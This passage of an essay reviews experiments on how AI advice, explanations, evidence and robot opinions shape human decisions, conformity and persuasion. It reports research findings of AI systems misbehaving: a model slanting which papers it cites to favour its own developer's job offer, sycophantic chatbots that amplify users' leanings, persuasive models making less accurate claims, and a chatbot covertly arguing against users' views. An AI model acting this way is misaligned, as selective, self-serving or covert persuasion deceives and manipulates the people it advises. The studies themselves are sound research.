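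The argument for this design is that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that the usual explanations make this worse because they only defend that option. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. The design is meant for medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers.

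Evaluative AI still involves the machine's judgement, because someone or something has to choose which three conditions to highlight and how strongly each symptom counts. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, the evidence favoured a medium price, but the correct answer was high. Everyone in the follow-up who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

Miller also admits that the approach will probably take more effort, that people may like it less for that reason, and that those who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Kornowicz (2024) found some support for these concerns in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In that experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education.

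| AI support | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score, where lower is better, were not significant. Adding a recommendation to the evidence changed the score from 0.185 to 0.201, which could easily be chance. With only four estimates per person, the study could have missed a moderate effect. People also had little to gain from the AI, because its own score of 0.178 was only slightly better than the score of people working alone. All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the two without, and 63% of the people who had to request the evidence opened all of it every time.

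Experts may care more about being able to check a system's prediction than about getting one. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the development of a hospital system that estimates babies' risk of cerebral palsy from videos. The clinicians came to trust it when a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments, even though they had no detailed explanation of how it worked. The case study covered only three clinicians and nine infants, and it examined trust, not the quality of decisions.

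### The same accuracy with different errors

Two people can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two situations apart from how readily the person says "yes". It starts with two proportions. The hit rate, H, is how often a person says that something is present when it is, and the false alarm rate, F, is how often the person says so when it isn't. Two measures follow from them:

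d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The sensitivity, d′, is higher when a person is better at telling the two situations apart. The criterion, c, is 0 when a person favors neither answer, positive when the person needs strong evidence to say "yes", and negative when weak evidence is enough.

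Suppose Ana examines 100 pairs of fingerprints that match and 100 that don't. She reports a match for 80 of the first set and 20 of the second, so her hit rate is 80% and her false alarm rate is 20%. That gives a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Ben reports a match for 88 of the first set and 31 of the second, which gives nearly the same d′, 1.67, but a c of −0.34. Ana is right 160 times and Ben 157 times, so their accuracy alone wouldn't show that Ben misses fewer real matches (12 rather than 20) but wrongly links more pairs (31 rather than 20).

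Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to study recommendations. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some words seemed to fit the theme but were misleading. Participants did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. One group had no AI, and another could explore evidence and uncertainty but received no recommendation. The other three groups received recommendations that were correct 70% of the time. One of these groups had only the recommendation, one also had an explanation, and one also had a tool for exploring other interpretations.

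The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in d′, but the criterion, c, changed. Compared with no AI, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, and a recommendation with the exploration tool by 0.21. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lead people to accept weaker evidence. People who received recommendations, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion further between the first ten rounds and the last ten.

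It is less clear whether evidence alone is safer than a bare recommendation. The two differ by 0.10, which could be chance, since the standard error of each comparison with the no-AI group was 0.06. The difference between evidence alone and recommendations with explanations is much larger. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation.

A lower criterion doesn't prove that people relaxed their own standards, because the formula uses only their final answers. In another invented example, a cautious person working alone has a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which gives a c of 1.08. An AI that is right 70% of the time has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%. If the person copies the AI in one round out of ten and otherwise works as before, the rates become 34% and 7.5%, and c falls to 0.93. The person's own threshold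 stays the same, but c drops by about 0.16, close to what Benk and Miller found for a bare recommendation.

Whether a lower criterion is worse depends on the task. Participants without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with an estimated c of 1.16, so recommendations moved people towards a neutral position. That shift could be harmful in a criminal investigation, where a false alarm may mean accusing an innocent person, but it might be welcome in screening for a treatable disease.

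Benk and Miller also report that people who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′ but did not differ in their criterion, and suggest that expertise does not protect people from the influence of a recommendation. But the participants were members of the public, not professionals. To support the claim, a study would have to show that recommendations shift experts' criterion as much as novices'.

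### Evidence that people can check

People may also be better at rejecting a wrong verdict when they can check it against evidence from another source. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict of true or false and its degree of certainty, and they could open two documents it had based the verdict on. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation. Participants then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

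Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% when it was wrong. The explanations did not significantly affect these rates. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies that provided links to outside websites, people followed them only 10% to 28% of the time.

The difference between 73% and 36% is much larger than in the house-price experiment, where people who saw the prediction agreed with it 82% of the time when it was correct and 74% when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the evidence about houses came from the same model as the prediction, so when the prediction was wrong, the evidence tended to be misleading too. The documents about the claims came from other sources, so a reader could notice that the AI had misread them. The tasks also differed in other ways. In particular,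 someone who doubted the AI about a claim could ask for more research without having to find the right answer.

Every group in the fact-checking study saw a verdict, so the study can't show what the verdict added. There is a clue in the pilot sessions, where Warren and colleagues asked people to say whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. People often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people engage with the AI.

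*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, in the same kind of task, people relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident when they used the evidence. Reading the evidence may have made them more independent, or people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to read it. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the system less did use the evidence more.

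### Recommendations under time pressure

A recommendation might help most in medical emergencies, which leave little time to weigh evidence. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this with 35 doctors and other trauma providers. Each saw 12 simulated cases, based on real patients at a children's hospital, and decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice described each case for about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 more seconds to finish.

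Three of the cases had no AI support. In another three, a display gathered the patient's vital signs and injuries and highlighted abnormal values. In the remaining six, the display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation once the voice had finished. Nine of the 12 recommendations each person received were correct.

Mastrianni and colleagues found that the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI, a significant improvement. With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant difference. Neither display slowed people down. This is the best result for recommendations among these experiments, but it doesn't show that the recommendation itself made the difference. The direct comparison of the two displays gave an odds ratio of 1.44, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 2.14, which includes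 1, or no difference.

The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. In about a third of decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation was due to appear. Among the rest, only 15 answers changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation. Participants were already doing better before they saw any recommendation. When they chose their final answer while the voice was still speaking, they were correct 64% of the time in cases where a recommendation was due and 55% of the time in cases with information alone, although the displays were the same up to that point. A small part of this gap may exist because people who later corrected a mistake no longer counted as having answered early. The rest can't be an effect of the advice and may be chance.

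Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and some valued being made to stop and think when the AI disagreed. Twelve said they had ignored them. Some also worried about the legal consequences of overriding a recommendation, a concern unrelated to whether the recommendation is correct.

### Recommendations and blame

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to study real bail decisions, analysing about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Judges could already find out whether an algorithm rated a defendant as a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The method of calculating the ratings stayed the same, and high-risk defendants received no recommendation, so they could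 serve as a comparison group.

Releases without money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this increase may have come from the risk ratings, because the law also required judges to consider them, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation among defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Judges would have learned almost nothing new from a "low risk" rating for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, yet releases without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points in this group.

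Albright explains the change with a model of what a mistake costs the judge. In simplified form, a judge demands money bail when:

chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed for it > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, which would mean a loss of 10 for the judge. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would mean a loss of 3. The judge's expected loss is 2 from misconduct and 1.5 from money bail, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation to release the defendant halves the blame for misconduct, the expected loss from misconduct falls to 1, and the judge doesn't demand money. The judge's view of the defendant is the same in both cases. As Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

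The results fit this explanation, but they don't rule out others. The recommendation had the authority of a state law, and judges may have followed it because they thought that was their duty. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, although a few words to a court officer were enough. Each of these explanations is closer to normative than to informational influence, since the judge responds to what legislators and the public expect. The algorithm matters because they may later ask why the judge ignored its advice.

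## How an AI system's opinion affects which facts it gives

Experimenters choose the evidence, so they can show everyone the same facts. In ordinary use, the chatbot that gives an opinion usually also chooses which facts and arguments to mention. Its opinion can therefore influence people even if the chatbot never states it, by changing what they learn about the question.

Suppose Maya asks a chatbot whether to leave her job. The new job pays more and would let her lead a team, while her current job is more interesting and closer to home. All four facts are true, and each doubles the odds that the option it supports is the better one. Maya starts at even odds, knowing none of them. If she hears all four, they cancel out and she stays at 50%. If the chatbot mentions the pay, the team and the commute but not the more interesting work, the odds become 2 to 1 for leaving, or 67%. If it leaves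 out the team instead, the probability that leaving is better is 33%. Both answers are accurate and include points on each side, so Maya has little reason to suspect that something is missing.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Value Leakage*. Their imaginary user had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which usually supports taking the duller offer. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, cited this paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. When the offer came from Anthropic, its summaries of the paper also favoured leaving the current job more strongly. About 55% of the answers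 about an Anthropic offer mentioned a possible conflict of interest. The OpenAI models in the test showed no bias towards their own company.

### The model's view and the user's leaning

A chatbot's answer can lean towards the model's own view, towards the user's, or towards neither. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, separated these influences in six language models, using 220 questions with no agreed answer. They first made each model choose a side, and they call this choice the model's own position, without assuming that it reflects a belief. In new conversations, a user then leaned towards one side or the other and asked for help thinking the question through. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score means that the reply supports the side the first model had chosen. Two measures follow from each pair of scores:

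own influence = (score when user agrees + score when user disagrees) ÷ 2

ask influence = (score when user agrees − score when user disagrees) ÷ 2

A user "agrees" if they lean towards the side the model chose. A model that always argues for its own side scores +4 whether the user agrees or disagrees, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. A model that always supports the user scores +4 when the user agrees and −4 when the user disagrees, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. When asked whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay, Claude Sonnet 5 had chosen "acceptable". One of its replies to a user who agreed scored 1.5 and one to a user who disagreed scored 2.0, so both users got a case for asking. For these two replies, its own influence was 1.75 and its ask influence was −0.25.

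The table below gives the averages for 50 questions on public policy. The two columns of scores come from adding and subtracting the two influences.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Score when user agrees | Score when user disagrees | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
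| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT amplified the user's position, whichever it was. Sonnet and Muse mostly abstained. When they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so only Muse was usually withholding a strong view when it abstained.

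Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user. Its replies on cancelling student debt all began with "No", whatever the user's opinion. But its replies to users who disagreed with it were almost neutral on average, so it must have sided with the user on some other questions.

When a user asked for the strongest argument for one side, all six models argued for that side at nearly full strength, with hardly any trace of their own position. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the differences in advice come from training, whether or not the developers intended them.

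The models' own positions had the most influence on moral dilemmas and the least on public policy. Pradhan and colleagues report that, for every model, this influence was more than four times as strong on moral dilemmas as on policy. That can't be true of Grok, which scored 1.52 on policy, because four times that is more than the maximum score of 4. The ratio makes more sense as an average.

The researchers didn't test what causes this difference. They note that public tests of political bias exist, but they found no comparable test for contested moral advice. Developers may therefore have worked harder to keep their models neutral on politics. The choice of questions may also matter. One dilemma asked whether an executive should use a competitor's confidential information. Doing so is probably illegal, so a model that advises everyone against it isn't necessarily biased.

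Much of the influence came through one-sided considerations. When the user disagreed with the model's choice, 46% of replies gave one-sided criticism of the user's position, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't present any view as its own. This figure probably overstates how often users fail to notice the model's opinion, because it includes replies that give a clear verdict, such as that governments should not cancel student debt, without a phrase like "I think".

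Pradhan and colleagues tested whether a model's position causes the slant by altering the internal activity of the three models where this was possible. They identified a pattern that differed between requests that matched the model's position and requests that opposed it, then pushed the activity in the opposite direction. Qwen's average score moved from 1.29 in favour of its own side to 1.76 against it. Ministral's advice also reversed, although about half its replies became garbled when the push was at full strength. Muse's advice barely changed. The study had no human users, so it can't show whether people follow such advice.

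### Slanted advice that brought people closer together

A chatbot can also choose which considerations to mention to suit the user. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and support what they already seem to think. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how sycophancy affects choices in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Each of 1,510 people in the United States completed ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a lot of money or a little. They then had no chat, a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Finally, they made their choice.

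The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side. According to the published estimates, it raised a given consideration about 40% of the time when that consideration supported the user's leaning and 26% when it opposed the leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann report a difference of 28.7 percentage points, but that figure is the sum of two gaps of about 14 points, one for considerations favouring a higher choice and one for those favouring a lower choice. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the rates were about 45% and 15%.

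Even so, the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting with the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% had expected the gap to grow. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same as no chat, so sycophancy did reduce the convergence.

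Beliefs changed less clearly than choices. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly change the gap between the two groups in their confidence that the best choice lay on their own side. The two groups' estimates of what other participants would choose moved 0.11 standard deviations closer together. People also became more confident in their final decisions, and their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

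Maya's four considerations show how slanted advice can have this effect. Suppose Maya knows only the two reasons to stay, so she puts the probability that leaving is better at 20%. Her colleague Tom has the same choice but knows only the two reasons to leave, so he puts it at 80%. A sycophantic chatbot repeats each person's two reasons and adds one from the other side. Two thirds of the reasons it gives support the user, close to the 62% that Conlon and Schwardmann measured. But only the third reason is new, and it moves Maya to 33% and Tom to 67%. If they also guess that the chatbot has held back another equally strong reason from the other side, both arrive at 50%. If they instead count the familiar reasons a second time, Maya falls to 11% and Tom rises to 89%, as most of the researchers expected.

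Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that people take information from the chatbot and allow for the slant they expect. Choices converged more when the chatbot mentioned more facts. They also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, who may know better what slant to expect. New information from the other side is probably not the whole explanation, because supporting and opposing considerations seemed to carry about equal weight. But these are correlations within the experiment, and the researchers warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity.

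### How much information persuades

Experiments on political persuasion also suggest that what a chatbot tells people matters a great deal. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers told the models to persuade, so these were not ordinary requests for advice. Each model used one of several strategies at random, such as storytelling or appeals to the user's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.

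Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models their developers trained for general use. In fact-checking, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but the most persuasive models were less accurate when they used the strategy of concentrating on facts. With that strategy, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other strategies.

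The 44% describes differences between conditions, and the model argued for a position in every condition, so information may not account for most of the persuasion. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and shifted opinions by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would account for only about 1.7 points. This calculation is too crude to take literally, since the slope may not hold down to zero claims and an argument can persuade without a checkable fact. But it shows that a strong link between claims and persuasion can leave much of the total effect unexplained.

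Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later found, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than elite debaters who had trained against it. When the AI had to match human message length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its advantage disappeared. Shorter messages also contain less of every other kind of explanation, so this limit didn't isolate the effect of facts. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which suggests that people were persuaded by what they took as information, whether or not it was true.

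The closest test of an opinion without evidence comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. In one version, the AI still said the theory was false but was told not to use evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. This was the only change to the conversation that substantially reduced its effect on people's beliefs. Telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them made little difference, as did telling participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds.

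Outside experiments, the effect of a chatbot's facts also depends on whether the topic comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot for everyday use. One version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten users of the covert version never had the subject come up. If it had no effect on them, the average effect on the others was only about 0.06. A chatbot therefore has limited influence on topics that people rarely raise, but someone who asks for advice, as Maya does, has already raised the topic.

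### What is left for the opinion itself

Bare opinion may still have some effect, but these results don't measure it. In the part of the conspiracy experiment that tested an AI without evidence, there was no comparison group that had no debunking conversation. Any remaining change in belief could therefore come from the AI's verdict, its friendliness or storytelling, or people giving a less extreme answer the second time.

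A verdict may also matter more when people have little else to base a judgment on. People who believe a conspiracy theory already have reasons for it, and an unsupported denial doesn't address those reasons. Someone guessing the price of an unfamiliar house has less of an existing view to defend, which may be why showing people a model's prediction changed their answers even when they could already see the evidence behind it.

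An AI system's opinion can also lead people to question its choice of facts. Suppose a chatbot tells Maya about the pay, the team and the commute at her job, then adds that it would leave. She may take this as a further reason to go. But she can also infer that the facts it chose probably favor leaving, and she may ask what other reasons there are to stay.

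## Changing a decision already made

Maya hadn't decided when she consulted the chatbot, so nobody can know what she would have done without it. If she had first written down "stay" and then changed it to "leave" after hearing the chatbot's opinion, we would know her original choice. The switch would also be strong evidence of influence, because she would have changed her mind despite having committed to an answer. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students conformed less often if they had first written their own answer on an erasable pad.

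It isn't proof, however, because people also have second thoughts without anyone's help, and being asked "do you want to change your answer?" may make them think the first answer was wrong. The problem is worst when the options are evenly matched. Someone who sees no difference between two words, and picks one at random each time, will contradict the first pick half the time even if nobody offers an opinion. Most people remember what they chose and stick to it, so the real figure is lower, but measuring it requires a control group.

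### Three robots in a picture game

Earlier attempts to repeat Asch's line experiment with robots had found no conformity. Salomons and colleagues suspected that people had refused to follow because the robots' answers were plainly false, so they chose a game without an obvious right answer. Thirty people each played 20 rounds of a version of the card game Dixit against three MyKeepons, snowman-shaped toy robots 15 cm tall, each with its own name, clothes and voice. In each round, the player saw a word, such as "irony", and chose which of six whimsical drawings represented it best.

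A shared screen then showed the 15 people in the experimental group how many players had chosen each card, but not who had chosen it. The 15 people in the control group saw only the cards. Everyone then made a final choice, either the same card or a different one. A fourth robot announced the "correct" card, and the screen showed each player's final choice by name.

The researchers measured conformity in six critical rounds. In each, two cards suited the word, and the researchers had programmed the three robots to choose whichever one the participant had not. Every participant therefore faced unanimous disagreement, and the robots didn't gain influence just by having the better card. The robots also stayed silent in these rounds, so they couldn't persuade anyone with words. In the other 14 rounds, they often agreed with the participant and sometimes disagreed with one another or changed their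 own answers, which made the game more believable and showed that participants could change their answers too.

The experimental group, who saw the robots' choices, changed their answers in 26 of 90 critical rounds in total (28.9%), compared with 5 of 90 (5.6%) in the control group. If the experimental group would otherwise have changed their answers as often as the control group did, about a fifth of their changes would have happened anyway, and seeing the robots' choices added about 23 percentage points. Two thirds of the experimental group switched to the robots' card at least once.

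The control group changed its choices more often in the rest of the game, with only 16% of its changes coming in critical rounds. That implies about 30 changes over 300 rounds. The group made these changes without seeing the robots' first choices, so it would be wrong to count every change as conformity.

Salomons and colleagues compare their 29% with the 37% in Asch's experiment. The comparison is loose, because Asch's students answered an easy question once, after hearing the others. The players in this study changed a choice they had already made, on a question with no clear answer.

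One critical round was less ambiguous than the researchers had intended. The word was "control", and every participant chose a drawing of a hand holding a tornado. The robots unanimously chose another card, and nobody followed them. This suggests that people used the robots' choices as evidence when they were unsure, which is called informational influence. Participants' own explanations support this. In the experimental group, 69% wrote that they had changed an answer because they thought the robots were cleverer or because they trusted the majority, and nobody mentioned pressure. One participant had been "on the fence" and doubted being "the lone right one".

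Other questionnaire answers complicate this account. Asked directly about pressure from the robots, the experimental group gave an average rating of 2.7 on a five-point scale, against 1.6 in the control group, and people who reported more pressure also switched more. But people may misjudge what influenced them. A third of the control group said that they had changed an answer because of the robots, although they never saw the robots' choices for a round until it was over. Salomons and some of the same colleagues studied pressure again in a 2021 experiment.

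### After the robots were wrong

Because both cards suited the word, the researchers could decide which one to call correct. Whatever the participant picked, they called the robots' choice correct in three critical rounds and the participant's first choice correct in the other three. The table shows how the experimental group behaved in the critical round that followed each of the four possible outcomes.

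| Outcome of a critical round | Followed the robots in the next one |
|---|---|
| Switched to the robots' card, which was correct | 55% |
| Switched to the robots' card, which was wrong | 29% |
| Kept own card, which was correct | 25% |
| Kept own card, which was wrong | 26% |

Salomons and colleagues conclude that people stopped conforming to the robots once they no longer trusted them. Of the participants who followed the robots and got a wrong answer, 56% never followed them again. One participant wrote that they had expected robots to be good at the game, but later ignored the robots' answers because most were wrong.

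This conclusion rests on few switches. The top two rows of the table have at most 26 between them, so the gap between 55% and 29% could easily be due to chance. The 56% is also close to what chance would produce, since someone who switched at random in 29% of critical rounds would have a 50% chance of not switching in either of the next two. And since nobody followed the robots on "control", anyone who had switched in the critical round before it counts as having stopped, whatever they thought of the robots by then.

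The bottom two rows are harder to explain by a simple loss of trust. People who kept their own card also learned whether the robots had been right. If they had been keeping track, they should have followed the robots more often after seeing them succeed than after seeing them fail, but they followed them 26% of the time after a success and 25% after a failure. Perhaps an agent's mistake matters mostly to the people it hurt. The experiment may also have been too small to show a difference.

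### Two robots and a choice between words

Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, used a similar task with questions about human values. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhats, robotic heads with projected faces. On each of 21 trials, the participant saw a set of AI-generated images representing a value and clicked on whichever of two words described it better. The robots then gave their answers aloud, one after the other, and the participant confirmed or changed their initial choice.

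To find images that fitted both words about equally well, the researchers had asked 60 other people to rate 55 sets on a seven-point scale running from one word to the other. They kept the 21 sets for which the most common rating, or more than half of all ratings, fell on the three middle points.

The two robots differed in how they described pictures in a separate task. One related the pictures to human life, for instance by saying it was "wonderful to have someone taking care of you". The other commented only on appearance, such as the pastel colours. Pusceddu and colleagues call the first style "value-aware", meaning that the robot seems to understand and consider what people care about. The table gives the number of trials of each kind, calculated from the published percentages.

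| Who disagreed with the participant's first answer | Trials | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 87 | 0 (0%) |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Both robots | 66 | 15 (22.7%) |

People changed their answers in 15 of the 66 trials (23%) in which both robots disagreed with them, and almost never otherwise. The difference is large, but the 66 trials came from 17 people, about four each, so a few easily swayed participants could have produced most of the changes.

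This experiment had no condition in which people could revise their answers without hearing the robots. The trials in which both robots agreed with the participant can't replace that condition, because agreement gives people a reason to keep their answer. The trials in which one robot agreed and the other disagreed are a better substitute, because the two opinions roughly cancelled out. People changed their answers in only four of those 204 trials, which suggests that they rarely change their answers unprompted.

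But the trials in which both robots disagreed with the participant may have been different from the start. Salomons and colleagues had their robots contradict each participant's own choice. The Furhats followed the same script for everyone, so both disagreed only with people who had happened to pick the other word. When the two robots gave the same answer, participants had already chosen it 57% of the time. If the robots' word was sometimes the more natural one, then in those trials the people they disagreed with had picked the less natural word, and some of them might have changed their answer even without the robots. The study had no control group to check this.

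Participants also took longer to give a final answer when both robots disagreed with them than when only one did. Pusceddu and colleagues suggest that the robots made them doubt their first answer. The evidence for this is weaker than for the switches, because the delay was not significant compared with trials where both robots agreed with the participant, and an overall test of the four situations narrowly missed significance. Moving the mouse to a different word may also take slightly longer than clicking on the same one again.

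The value-aware robot didn't clearly have more influence than the other robot. Of the 17 participants, 14 correctly identified the value-aware one. Participants rated it as more loyal and looked at it more than at the other robot while it was describing a picture. Only four answers changed when a single robot disagreed, three of them after the value-aware robot did, and four changes are too few to reveal a preference unless it is extreme. The experiment does show that people can notice and like a robot's apparent concern for human values without visibly deferring to it.

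### One robot, and a robot with two people

Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018), in *Mind in the Machine*, tested 49 students with a single Cozmo, a small toy robot with an animated face. In one task, the students chose between two colours or designs of the same item of clothing, which is a matter of taste. In the other, they chose which of two price tags offered the bigger discount, which has a correct answer. Each task had ten trials. After the student chose, Cozmo agreed in three trials and suggested the other option in seven, and the student then made a final choice.

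The researchers tested whether people follow a robot more if it seems to have a mind. They varied Cozmo's apparent agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). Students changed their clothing choices more often when Cozmo displayed more feeling. For the discounts, neither quality made a significant difference.

These results are fragile. Students expected a lot of agency from a robot in every condition, so the attempt to vary agency failed. The researchers noticed this partway through and asked the remaining 34 students what they expected of robots. When the analysis accounted for those expectations, the effect of feeling on clothing choices was no longer significant. A new pattern appeared in the discount task, where students changed their answers most when Cozmo showed high agency and little feeling. This pattern needs a new experiment to confirm it, because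 it appeared only after the adjustment and is based on 34 people spread over four versions of the robot.

The study also had no group that could revise their choices without a suggestion, so the total number of changes can't show how much Cozmo influenced the students. This is a serious gap for matters of taste, since someone choosing between a red and a blue shirt may well change their mind without a suggestion. It doesn't affect comparisons between versions of Cozmo, because every student had the same chance to reconsider.

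In a larger study, a robot's opinion had little effect on people's decisions but changed how they felt. *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Ting-Han Lin of the University of Chicago and colleagues. Pairs of strangers discussed eight personal questions, such as what matters most in a life well lived. Each person first answered alone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each answer, and the pair settled on a joint response.

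The first experiment, with 172 museum visitors in the United States, used NAO, a humanoid robot that summarised people's answers before judging them. Its objections grew harsher during the session, ending with lines such as "I am fundamentally opposed with your viewpoint." Partners felt closer to each other when NAO agreed with them and more distant when it disagreed. The second, with 150 people at a university in Israel, used a robot resembling a desk lamp, which could only nod or shake its head. Partners felt closer when the lamp treated them alike, and closest when it disagreed with both, as if they were united against it.

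The feedback did not significantly change the joint decisions in either experiment. Partners drew on each other's ideas about equally, even when the robot had sided with one of them. This result is less comparable to those of the picture games than it might seem, because the robots in Lin's experiments judged people's answers without proposing their own. When a robot rejected both answers, the pair had no third answer to adopt. Each person was also talking to someone who could explain and defend a view, which probably influenced them more than a robotic lamp's nod. Still, an agent's disagreement can evidently affect people without changing what they decide.

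### Whether deciding first protects people

In both picture games, people answered before hearing the robots but still switched to a unanimous group's answer about a quarter of the time, so answering first doesn't always stop people from giving in. These experiments can't show whether it makes this less likely, because nobody heard the robots before making a first choice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

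Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to take an extra step, which the researchers call a cognitive forcing function. In one version, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, as in a judge-advisor experiment. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds. The three versions did not differ significantly, so Buçinca and colleagues report them together. The table covers the first part of the task, finding the ingredient to remove.

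| Support | Correct, all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion after an extra step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the extra step reduced the share of answers that repeated its mistake from 64% to 48%, and people found the right ingredient more than three times as often. They still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

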